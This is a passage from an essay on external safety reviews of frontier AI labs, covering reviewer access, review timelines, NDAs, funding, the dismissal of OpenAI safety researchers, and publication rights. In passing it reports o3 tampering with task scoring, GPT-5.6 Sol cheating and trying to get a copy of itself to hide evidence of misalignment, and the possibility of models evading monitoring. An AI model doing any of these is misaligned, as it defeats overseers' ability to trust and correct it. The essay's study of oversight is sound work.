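OpenAI's agreement with METR covers much of the July list, but for only one run. If a bad behavior began in an earlier run, METR might see it but be unable to trace its origin. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's alignment proposal.

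Apollo's terms provide well for training evidence but less well for interviews. OpenAI approves the interviewees, so even if no manager sits in, it knows who they are and can leave out people with awkward opinions. Apollo's right to suggest names helps only if it already knows whom to ask for.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but several critics say the November agreements don't provide it. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors, presumably Apollo and Transluce, seem to have real permission to talk to employees. She said none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

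Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, argued more broadly that embedded auditing will achieve its aims only if auditors get an employee's access, as opposed to "being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI had recently fired Korbak, so he is not a neutral observer, but he had seen how the company dealt with outside reviewers. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's announcement of the pilots did not mention Altman's promise.

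OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and use a set process to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

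The lack of a standard is a poor defence, because Altman chose the phrase himself and Anthropic had put a version of it into practice a month earlier. OpenAI's policy of matching each reviewer's access to the question under review is a better one. Goodfire, for example, can analyse a model's activations without reading what staff write to each other. But Apollo has to judge whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, and staff messages are part of the evidence for that. An employee who sees an agent do something strange may well mention it on Slack long before anyone files a report, if anyone ever does.

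OpenAI has reason to be careful with its internal messages. They contain research ideas, product plans and private matters about staff, and METR now has people working inside Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. OpenAI could reduce this risk by having assessors work on its premises and search only the channels where staff discuss agents and monitoring.

The approved list is harder to defend. An employee who approaches Apollo uninvited may know about a problem that OpenAI overlooked when it drew up the list. If Apollo has to involve the company first, that employee has a good reason to keep quiet. Apollo can ask for more names, but that doesn't help much because it can't request someone whose concerns it has never heard about.

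According to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad para investigar la subversión de modelos*, Apollo calls the pilot an "ambitious first step" and says that truly independent scrutiny needs employee-level access, including to training data and evaluation records. OpenAI's terms give its assessors more access than most outside reviewers have had, but not employee-level access on any ordinary reading.

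### Six people in a large company

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticize the arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process, while six people who try to read everything an employee can read and also design their own tests will spend most of their time keeping up. He still prefers the arrangement to nothing, and thinks Anthropic should add reviewers as its models become more capable.

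Krell is right that the team can't cover the whole company, but how much this matters depends on what the team is looking for. Suppose it can examine a share f of the company's work, chosen at random, and recognises every flaw it comes across. Its chance of finding one particular flaw is f. If there are k flaws, scattered independently, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If f is 10%, the team has a 10% chance of finding a flaw when there is only one, but about an 88% chance of finding at least one when there are 20. Six people could therefore learn fairly reliably that a company is careless, but they would probably miss a single disastrous mistake in an otherwise careful one. Consistent with this, one or two outsiders in the monitoring exercises found new vulnerabilities within three weeks, but nobody could conclude from their work that they had found them all.

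Good reviewers look first where a failure would do the most damage, and they follow up on what people tell them. A hint from one engineer can save a small team weeks of reading, so free contact with staff is more valuable when there are fewer reviewers. Apollo also has six people at OpenAI, with far less to cover, and may well examine its four claims more thoroughly than METR can examine the whole of Anthropic. But if the real danger lies outside those four claims, Apollo will have to rely mainly on hearing about it from employees whom OpenAI has approved.

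## Days, weeks or months: the time reviewers get

How much of a company six people can examine also depends on how long they have. This can be measured as working time, the hours they spend on the evidence, or as a calendar window, from the day they get access to the day they finish. They may spend much of the calendar window waiting for answers. It also matters whether the review ends before the decision it bears on, usually the decision to release a model.

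METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 took 29 days, but it was METR's turn to act for only about 15 of them. METR received the report on February 11, 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review 14 days later. Anthropic took six days to revise its report, and METR updated its review within a day. The review was published eight days later, after Anthropic had checked the text for sensitive information. METR has not said how many hours its small team worked. Anthropic had released the model six days before the review began.

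### Reviews of the written argument

| Review | Model release | Developer's report | Outside review | Days from release to review | Days from report to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the pilot sabotage report (Opus 4 and 4.1) | May 22 and August 5, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | 159 and 84 | 0 |
| METR on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | February 5, 2026 | February 11, 2026 | March 12, 2026 | 35 | 29 |
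| METR on automated R&D (Opus 4.6) | February 5, 2026 | February 2026 | May 2026 | At least 85 | At least 62 |
| SecureBio on chemical and biological weapons | Several models, with a cutoff of July 15, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | Still in progress on October 15, 2026 | At least 92 from the cutoff | At least 62 |

The table uses METR's date for the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic published the report late on February 10, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), so METR officially started work at about the time it became public. The SecureBio entry relies on Reuters, which described that review as ongoing in mid-October.

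All four reviews came after deployment. The pilot was the only case in which readers got the outside review together with the developer's argument, and by then people had been using Opus 4 for five months. METR's review of the automated R&D section took the longest of the three it completed, although it covered only one section. METR received the supporting material on March 6, sent a list of disagreements on March 25 and a full draft on April 14, and finished on April 27. By that time Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covers.

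One advantage of a late review is that the reviewer can see what happened when people used the model, as METR did in both of its 2026 reviews. Without outside evidence on automated R&D, METR might have rated some of its objections "critical", its label for a flaw serious enough to make it reject the main conclusion. So the same report might have failed a review before launch, when a failure could still have affected the decision.

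For some threats, the decision that matters is when to start using a model inside the company, not when to release it. A model that might sabotage the company's own research is a danger as soon as staff start using it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, surveyed developers in 2025 about when external testing ended. OpenAI said outsiders finished testing GPT-5 after the company had deployed it widely inside, while xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai said their external tests ended before broad internal use.

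### Tests before release

Outsiders given access before a launch have mostly tested the model, and they have had little time to do so. In April 2025, METR complained that it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. According to OpenAI, the work spanned 15 days. METR used only simple scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. It tested earlier checkpoints of the two models and received some of OpenAI's internal results to help interpret its own.

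| Test | Model release | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| METR on o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | 15 days |
| METR on GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Three weeks |
| UK AISI and Apollo Research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | About a week |
| SecureBio on Astra | September 2026 | Four business days |

The tests in the table had different purposes, so they can't show a precise trend, but pre-launch windows don't appear to have steadily grown. Some developers reported longer windows in the Future of Life Institute's survey: Google's longest continuous window was between three and five weeks, and xAI's was more than five. Neither company named its testers, so readers can't ask them whether they had enough time.

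Reviewers have had more time when their work wasn't tied to a launch. The Hugging Face investigators got six days on site, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is to last four months.

### What a short window does to the results

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks can use ordinary prompting and public benchmarks to find obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, build better scaffolds or repeat failed runs. These limits weaken elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, so a low score may result from the lack of time. A short review can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if testers have no time to check whether an alarming result was a fluke.

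Some of this is a matter of sample size. In METR's tests of o3, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs of one task, or about 21%. The standard error of a measured rate p over n runs is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

which here is about 8 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 9% to 40%. To halve the error, METR would need four times as many runs, or 96. A developer can partly make up for a short window here by providing enough computing power to do the runs at once. It can't do the same for work that has to happen in sequence, such as reading the first transcripts, noticing something odd and designing a test for it.

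A reviewer's questions to staff also come in sequence. If the developer takes two business days to answer and the reviewer needs one more to work out what to ask next, four business days allow one exchange and 20 allow six. Some of METR's questions about the Opus 4.6 report took several messages to settle. One concerned a test of whether the model could misbehave so rarely that nobody would catch it before deployment. Anthropic had reported only that it had not drawn out the model's full ability and had little confidence in the results. METR also wanted the score, and dropped the objection once Anthropic confirmed that the score was low.

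A reviewer who runs out of time also loses the chance to revise the review after the developer replies. For Opus 4.6 that round took a week, from METR's draft on February 25 to its updated review on March 4, and METR dropped several objections as a result. If METR had stopped at the draft, the public would have seen a list of objections without knowing which ones Anthropic could fix. The pilot review went through several rounds, and some disagreements remained. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which announced the pilot report, Anthropic's team wrote that more discussion and time could have resolved some of them, but that it preferred to publish. That was a reasonable choice, since readers could see the disagreements and the models were already in use.

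Short review periods also make other concessions less valuable. Charnock and colleagues point out that a reviewer with only a few days is unlikely to use detailed information about the model, even if the developer shares it freely.

### The 20-day minimum

According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers and most methods of testing for them. Their own access levels start from the same figure, and they assume that the number of testers stays the same as the testing period gets longer. Otherwise a developer could offer four weeks to a team too small to use them.

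METR had three-quarters of that minimum for GPT-5, and SecureBio had a fifth of it for Astra. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no frontier company appeared to have given reviewers more than 20 business days. xAI's survey answer of five weeks, or 25 business days, contradicts this, but Charnock and colleagues worked from public information, and xAI's claim is hard to check.

The minimum applies to "most" tests, and the Future of Life Institute notes that the Code doesn't require a company to use outside evaluators if its model has already proved comparably safe, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The minimum is also for testing a model. Charnock and colleagues mention no equivalent for reading a risk report, though METR's 2026 reviews suggest that this takes at least as long.

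A company could also start the 20 days early by giving reviewers an unfinished model, which might then change before release. It would be sensible for reviewers to do most of their work on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the final version. OpenAI says it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and launch candidates of o3, which goes some way towards this.

### Release schedules and periodic review

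Developers can fairly reply that a month is a long time in this industry. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5. Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, more than a third of that interval, and supervising the reviewers takes up staff who may also be preparing the launch. If a competitor doesn't wait, only the more careful company takes on the delay and extra work. Overlapping the review with the last weeks of training would shorten the delay, but staff would still have to supervise the reviewers.

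The alternative is to review companies at regular intervals, or continuously, instead of launch by launch. Developers argue for this, and so does METR, which wants the whole industry to adopt periodic outside assessment of the risks from companies' internal use of AI. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that governments require developers to engage external evaluators and to disclose results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis.

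Periodic review can also cover models that never launch. One example is "Model 2", an internal model that, according to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report and has no plans to release. Reviewers on a regular schedule can spend longer on difficult questions because no product launch depends on when they finish.

The weakness is the gap between reviews. Anthropic published its reports in February and August. The August report covered the period to July 15, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after that date. If the next report follows six months later, a model released just after a cutoff could be in wide use for half a year before any outsider reads the company's full argument about it. Anthropic may well have replaced the model by then.

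Periodic review can therefore take over most of the slow work, such as examining how a company monitors its agents or sets its danger thresholds. Reviewers still need to check before a launch what has changed since the last review, but this could be fairly quick if they already know the company. METR did something similar in June, when it used OpenAI's updated answers to an earlier questionnaire while evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. Embedded reviewers are well placed to do this check, provided the company tells them about a launch early enough for an objection to matter.

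### Whether one review can cover the next model

Anthropic has tried to make its arguments apply to more than one model. According to METR (2025), Anthropic claimed that its pilot report applied to future models within a stated scope. The Opus 4.6 report listed "load-bearing" claims that would have to stay true for its conclusion to cover near-future models. METR agreed with the conclusion for Opus 4.6 but only "mostly" agreed with it for near-future models.

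How well a conclusion about one model applies to another depends on the kind of claim that supports it. A claim that a model can't do something dangerous should usually hold for weaker models, but it is no evidence about stronger ones. The February report on automated R&D used this logic, so it covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models but not Mythos Preview. However, models can't always be ranked from weaker to stronger. Anthropic described Model 2 as better than Claude Mythos 5 in some areas and worse in others.

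Claims about a model's goals carry over poorly from one model to the next, as METR's doubts about judging Opus 4.6 by Opus 4.5 suggest. Claims about the company's own systems stay valid longest. In its Opus 4.6 review, METR noted that Anthropic monitored about 10% of the use of its coding tool, Claude Code, and recommended moving closer to 100%. That finding would apply to the next model until Anthropic changed the coverage. But whether the monitoring is good enough would still depend on the new model, which might be better at avoiding it.

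A reviewer's conclusion can go out of date, as Anthropic's own ratings show. In February Anthropic called the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models very low, and in August, The Next Web reports, it raised the rating to low. A reviewer who agreed with the February rating had not agreed with the August one. If a developer decides by itself that an old review covers a new model, it attributes to the reviewer a judgement the reviewer never made. METR guarded against this by stating that its automated R&D review did not apply to Mythos Preview.

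## Nondisclosure agreements, payment and protection from retaliation

METR was free to tell readers that its review did not cover Mythos Preview. A reviewer under a strict nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which one party promises to keep the other's information secret, might not be. NDAs are ordinary in business, and a developer would be foolish to show outsiders its training records without one. But the wording determines what a reviewer can disclose, and the public has seen almost none of it.

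### What the agreements cover

No developer or reviewer appears to have published the full text of an NDA for an AI review. Reuters has seen one contract and reports that it can bar evaluation firms from publishing confidential information in their reports without the developer's consent. The table lists the usual clauses of a commercial NDA and the problems each could cause in a review.

| Clause | What it usually settles | Possible trouble for a review |
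|---|---|---|
| Definition of confidential information | Which facts are secret, with exceptions for facts that are already public or that the recipient learned independently | A broad definition can cover the reviewer's own findings |
| Permitted use | The purpose for which the recipient may use the information | The reviewer can't follow up a problem outside the agreed topic, or use the knowledge at another company |
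| Duration | How long the recipient must keep quiet | The secrecy outlasts the model |
| Remedies | What the owner can seek after a breach, such as a court order or damages | A small nonprofit holds back a finding it was entitled to publish, because it can't afford a dispute |
| Existence of the agreement | Whether the parties may say that they work together | The public can't tell which models outsiders have examined |

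The definition of confidential information probably matters most. Suppose a reviewer reads the logs of the filter in the biological weapons example and finds that the filter missed 8% of dangerous requests. The logs are clearly confidential. If the contract also treats everything the reviewer learns from them as confidential, the 8% figure is confidential too, and under the language Reuters saw, the developer would decide whether the reviewer could share it. A narrower definition could list the secrets, such as the filter's design, and let the reviewer report how well the filter works.

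The length of an NDA is a bigger problem in AI than in most industries. A two-year term would be normal elsewhere, but if Anthropic kept releasing models 73 days apart, as it did with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it could release ten newer models before the reviewer was free to speak.

Reviewers also have their own secrecy rules, and METR has published part of its policy. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), the policy sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed, and covers METR's relationships with developers as well as the models. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". The policy warns them that even confirming they *don't* have access to a model reveals information. That makes sense, because if a reviewer usually denied having access, declining to comment would suggest that it did. But it also means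 that outsiders can learn nothing from METR's silence about a model. A developer could easily fix this after each release by naming everyone who had reviewed the model, or saying that nobody had.

The policy also limits what METR's staff say about AI companies in general. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Unless they are making an official statement, they should avoid sweeping claims that no company's models can yet do something, because their confidence might reveal what they have seen in private. As a result, some of the best-informed people in the public debate have to argue as though they had read only the published material.

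### Why developers want secrecy

An outside reviewer could reveal in one sentence a training method that may have taken a company years to find. Anthropic and OpenAI are also seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock market listings, as Reuters notes, so they have more to lose from a leak than they did a few years ago. US law also gives them a reason to require NDAs, because it protects a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that showed its methods to reviewers without an NDA could weaken its claim against anyone who later copied those methods.

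Developers and reviewers disagree much less about withholding customer data and dangerous technical detail. SecureBio withholds hazardous biological information from its own reports, so a developer hardly needs a contract to require this. SecureBio identifies such material with a refusal set called BioTIER, or by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments.

Staff who move between companies are the hardest problem, because they remember secrets that a contract forbids them to use. A researcher who has seen a training method fail at one company will tend to avoid it at the next, perhaps without thinking about it, and the first company would struggle to prove that anything leaked. The only sure protection is to keep the secret from the reviewer. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that evaluators may also work for other companies,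 which seems to be why Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR's embedded team.

### What the precautions cost

In October 2026, Reuters reported that two measures to prevent leaks were under discussion. Company employees would watch embedded reviewers work, and a reviewer embedded at one laboratory could not work at another at the same time.

An observer does little harm when the work is technical, as the summer's exercise on OpenAI's monitoring system showed. But in an interview, an engineer who thinks managers rushed a safety test probably won't say so in front of a colleague. Constant observation would also rule out the private staff interviews that METR has asked for. A developer could reasonably have someone present while reviewers handle sensitive code, but let them interview staff in private.

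Banning simultaneous work does more harm when the ban applies to a whole organisation than when it applies to individuals. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), so the six at Anthropic are already more than a tenth of them. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that neither company insists on an organisation-wide ban. With so few qualified reviewers, such a ban would leave some developers with nobody suitable. A ban on individuals is much easier to accept, but it would stop someone who knows how Anthropic monitors its agents from reviewing OpenAI's monitoring at the same time, and that person is the most likely to notice what it lacks.

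Reviewers can instead restrict who sees information within their own organization. Boero reports that METR's team at Anthropic is separate from the rest of METR and has signed its own agreements. In ordinary evaluations, METR similarly lets only the researchers on a project see what the unreleased model writes. These restrictions limit the damage if someone steals a password or talks carelessly. But they presumably also prevent the six members of the Anthropic team from showing a puzzling log to a METR specialist outside the team, and other METR staff from checking the evidence behind a report that carries METR's name.

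### The reviewer's secrets

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators also need privacy from developers, because their independence and results are hard to trust without it. For example, a company that sees the test questions could train its next model on them.

SecureBio's contract forbids firms to train on any part of its evaluations, and SecureBio also takes its own precautions. It keeps a holdout set, a group of tasks that nobody outside SecureBio has seen, and regularly compares a model's scores on those tasks with its scores on the shared ones. Much higher scores on the shared tasks would suggest a leak. SecureBio also puts canary strings (unique snippets of text) into its tests so that it can search for stray copies, and gives developers only overall scores so that they can't tune a model to particular tasks.

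The comparison can be fairly sensitive. If a model truly has the same ability on both sets, with 100 tasks in each and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.07.

A gap of 20 percentage points would therefore be hard to explain by chance if the two sets are equally difficult, but a gap of 5 points would mean very little.

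### AEF-1 and the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum has written AEF-1, a common standard for outside evaluations. SecureBio, a member of the forum, helped develop AEF-1 and has described under five headings how it applies the standard.

- **Access and resources.** SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer will release, and for versions without safety filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was insufficient, its public report says so.
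- **Conflicts of interest.** No funding may depend on the results, and no AI developer may control SecureBio's work. SecureBio discloses who funded each assessment.
- **Analytic autonomy.** SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis and writing of its public reports, after giving developers a chance to identify confidential business information.
- **Transparent methods and results.** It reports which tests it ran, with which tools and model versions, and how long it had access.
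- **Sensitive information.** It removes hazardous details and protected intellectual property, but developers may not redact results to hide poor performance. It also indicates whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

These are good rules for a reviewer, but they don't require a developer to provide anything. As SecureBio applies AEF-1, a reviewer with poor access can still comply by disclosing how poor it was. SecureBio's stated principles also cover "model assessments", which may not include its review of Anthropic's risk report. In that review, SecureBio works on Anthropic's first tier and needs approval to publish, which a reader who knew only that it had adopted AEF-1 might not expect.

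On September 18, six days after Amodei and Altman promised embedded evaluators, the Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to all frontier AI companies. Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, all in a personal capacity. According to Reuters, more than 200 researchers had signed by October.

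| Condition | What the signatories want | An arrangement that would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Full editorial control, no ownership or governance by an AI company, no other significant business with it, and no pay that depends on findings | A reviewer that also sells the developer's products |
| Different viewpoints | Several organisations with different expertise, free to report where they disagree | One reviewer for every kind of risk |
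| Transparency | Narrower NDAs, direct contact with the board, and publication after a time-limited redaction process | An NDA that hides the terms of the review |
| Protection from retaliation | Reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | A developer that stops paying after criticism |
| Access | The access of senior staff who do similar work, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties | OpenAI's approved list of interviewees |

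The signatories would let a developer redact trade secrets before publication, but their access condition makes no exception for the company's own intellectual property, so reviewers would still see them. Redacting after review is the right order for finding errors, because a reviewer who has seen the training method can tell whether it matters. But it requires developers to trust the reviewers completely, and the letter doesn't address the worry that reviewers may later join a rival. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the most generous in force, but it still doesn't meet the access condition, since Anthropic withholds its architecture and legally privileged information.

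The three early adopters of AEF-1 that the Forum names are all reviewers: Transluce, in an evaluation concerning mental health; METR, in the Frontier Risk Report; and SecureBio. Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted parts of what the letter asks for, but neither appears to have adopted all five conditions. Some of the letter's signatories have a stake in its requests because they work for organisations that would receive the protected funding.

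### Who chooses, and who pays

The developer normally picks its own reviewer, as it would pick a consultant. Most of the candidates are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that this could make them financially dependent on the companies whose products they assess. Reviewers have dealt with this problem in different ways.

METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments. METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, as OpenAI did for the Hugging Face investigation. METR needs donors to replace the fees it forgoes, and it currently has them. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024.

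Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and it generally asks the companies it evaluates for the market rate. Payment can't depend on the outcome. Apollo also refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its evaluation. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover its costs and takes no payment for other work.

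Donations protect METR from a developer's finance department, but few organisations could raise $71 million, and donors can have views of their own. Apollo's model could support a much larger field. Its weakness is the next contract. A developer may promise that this year's fee doesn't depend on the findings and still hire someone else next year. Suppose a developer rehires a reviewer each time with probability r. The expected number of further contracts is

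r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r).

A reviewer with a 90% chance of being rehired after each contract can expect nine more contracts on average. If a harsh report reduced that chance to 50%, the reviewer could expect only one. The report would therefore cost the reviewer eight future fees, on average, without breaking any rule against contingent payment.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to funding Accenture's work directly because the work is urgent, but argues that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. In a pooled system, developers would pay into a common fund, so a critical report need not affect the reviewer's income. Whoever runs the fund would also have to choose the reviewers, or a developer could still avoid anyone who had criticised it.

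Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group, and points out that the letter's signatories object to this kind of relationship. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's evaluation fee, so in one sense it is more independent than a small nonprofit. But Accenture owns Faculty and does better when businesses trust Claude, and Faculty's task is to judge whether Claude deserves that trust. Faculty could usefully test safeguards under those conditions, but it would be a poor choice as the only reviewer of a disputed risk claim.

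An unpaid review can still come with other conditions. METR took no money for its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, but Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could still read and change the summary before METR approved the final version.

Reviewers also depend on developers for access, which they can lose even if they charge no fee. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's donors can replace a lost fee, but only OpenAI can let METR read OpenAI's training logs. The Hugging Face investigators admitted that their wish not to discourage future invitations had influenced their drafting. A developer can have this effect without threatening anyone, and if it stops inviting a critical reviewer, it can say that it wanted different expertise.

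Andrew Freedman, whose policy nonprofit Fathom wants governments to license evaluators, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on the laboratories for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing would help exclude careless firms, but it would do less to reduce the incentive to rubber-stamp if developers could still choose freely among licensed evaluators.

### OpenAI's dismissals

Reviewers rely on the company's employees for leads and explanations, and those employees can lose their jobs. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been its main technical contact.

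KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports three former employees' accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done or when. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had previously had access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

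CNBC reports that Balesni and Korbak both believe they were dismissed over their communication with evaluators. But in his own post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak writes that contact with METR was the reason OpenAI gave him. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

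OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described in their public letter. OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that their mishandling of sensitive information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It declined to give details, as employers usually do in such cases. METR declined to comment.

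Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right. Both may be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to METR could pass on something he shouldn't, and a company tired of his criticism could treat the mistake more severely than it otherwise would. OpenAI could have reduced the suspicion by giving the three its reasons in writing, but Korbak says it didn't.

The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If many employees feel that way, embedded reviewers will get guarded answers even in private interviews. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz called those rules "a key early test" in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

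The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from METR, but it didn't, and METR was among the four organisations that signed agreements in November. Apollo's approved list of interviewees at least gives staff a clear rule about what is allowed, but it doesn't help an employee who isn't on the list and wants to raise a concern. The Forum's letter wouldn't help that employee much either, because its condition on retaliation protects evaluators and doesn't mention the staff who talk to them.

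### Safe harbours

Many researchers examine AI models uninvited, using the public product. They have not signed an NDA, but the terms of service may forbid what they do. A safe harbour is a promise, made by a company or written into law, that researchers who act in good faith and follow certain rules will not face punishment for their research.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and colleagues, Stanford HAI, 2025) reviewed the policies of seven major AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Companies' terms prohibited users from jailbreaking models (getting round their refusals), even to study threats to national security, and researchers who did so risked account bans or legal action. According to the brief, some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. In July 2023, many leading AI companies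 had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour.

The proposal borrows from computer security, where many companies promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws responsibly, and the US Department of Justice provides legal safeguards. For AI, the protection would need to cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, since a researcher without an account can't test the company's models.

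Developers can fairly object to a safe harbour for outside researchers because a biologist testing whether a model will explain how to grow a pathogen types much the same words as someone who wants to grow one, and the company can't tell them apart in its logs. A workable safe harbour would probably require researchers to identify themselves and report dangerous findings privately first, and would leave the most hazardous tests to vetted organisations. These conditions would exclude some honest amateurs, but the safe harbour would still protect far more people than a handful of contracts can.

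A safe harbour would do less for METR or Apollo than for researchers who test without permission, because METR and Apollo already have it. They could still lose the next invitation, which a company can withhold without suing or suspending anyone. Some countries' laws protect financial auditors from dismissal over an unwelcome opinion, while AI reviewers mostly have to rely on their contracts.

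## Who decides what a review may publish

Those contracts also settle who decides what a reviewer's report may say. The terms range from the strictest, where the developer tells the public what the reviewer found, to the freest, where the reviewer publishes without showing the developer anything first. Most agreements fall in between, and they differ mainly in whether the reviewer may tell readers that something is missing.

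| Arrangement, from least to most free | Real example | What readers can learn about the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The developer summarises the findings | Outside tests described in OpenAI's system cards | Only what the developer mentions |
| The reviewer writes the report, and the developer must approve it | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol; SecureBio on Anthropic's first tier | Only what the developer approves |
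| The developer redacts, and the reviewer may not disclose the redactions | METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring | That the developer had a right to redact |
| The developer can redact any confidential information, and the reviewer may say so | METR on Anthropic's research speed; Apollo Research at OpenAI | That something is missing, and whether it matters |
| The developer redacts within set categories, and the reviewer may describe and contest it | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | What sort of material is missing, and whether the reviewer objects |
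| The developer has no say before publication | The LessWrong assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Whatever the reviewer chooses to explain |

Reviewers with less inside information are freer to decide what they publish. The LessWrong assessment used public material, so it presumably needed nobody's permission, but it couldn't settle questions that a short talk with Anthropic's staff might have answered.

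### Summaries and approval rights

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Readers can then find everything in one document, but OpenAI decides what is relevant. A tester whose main worry was left out of the card would need a separate right to publish it. With Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but METR had final approval.

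In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about it. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information. METR writes that it changed no conclusions or tone because of the review, and that it was free to publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on nonpublic information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

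OpenAI doesn't seem to have used this right to protect its image. In the approved post, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR also described incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Still, if the only purpose of approval is to catch trade secrets, it is odd to leave it to a communications team, because engineers and lawyers are better able to recognise them.

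An approval right can distort the public record even if a developer rarely uses it. Suppose reviewers reach an unfavourable conclusion in a share q of their reviews, and the developer blocks a share b of those reports but approves all the favourable ones. The unfavourable share of published reports is then

q(1 − b) / (1 − qb).

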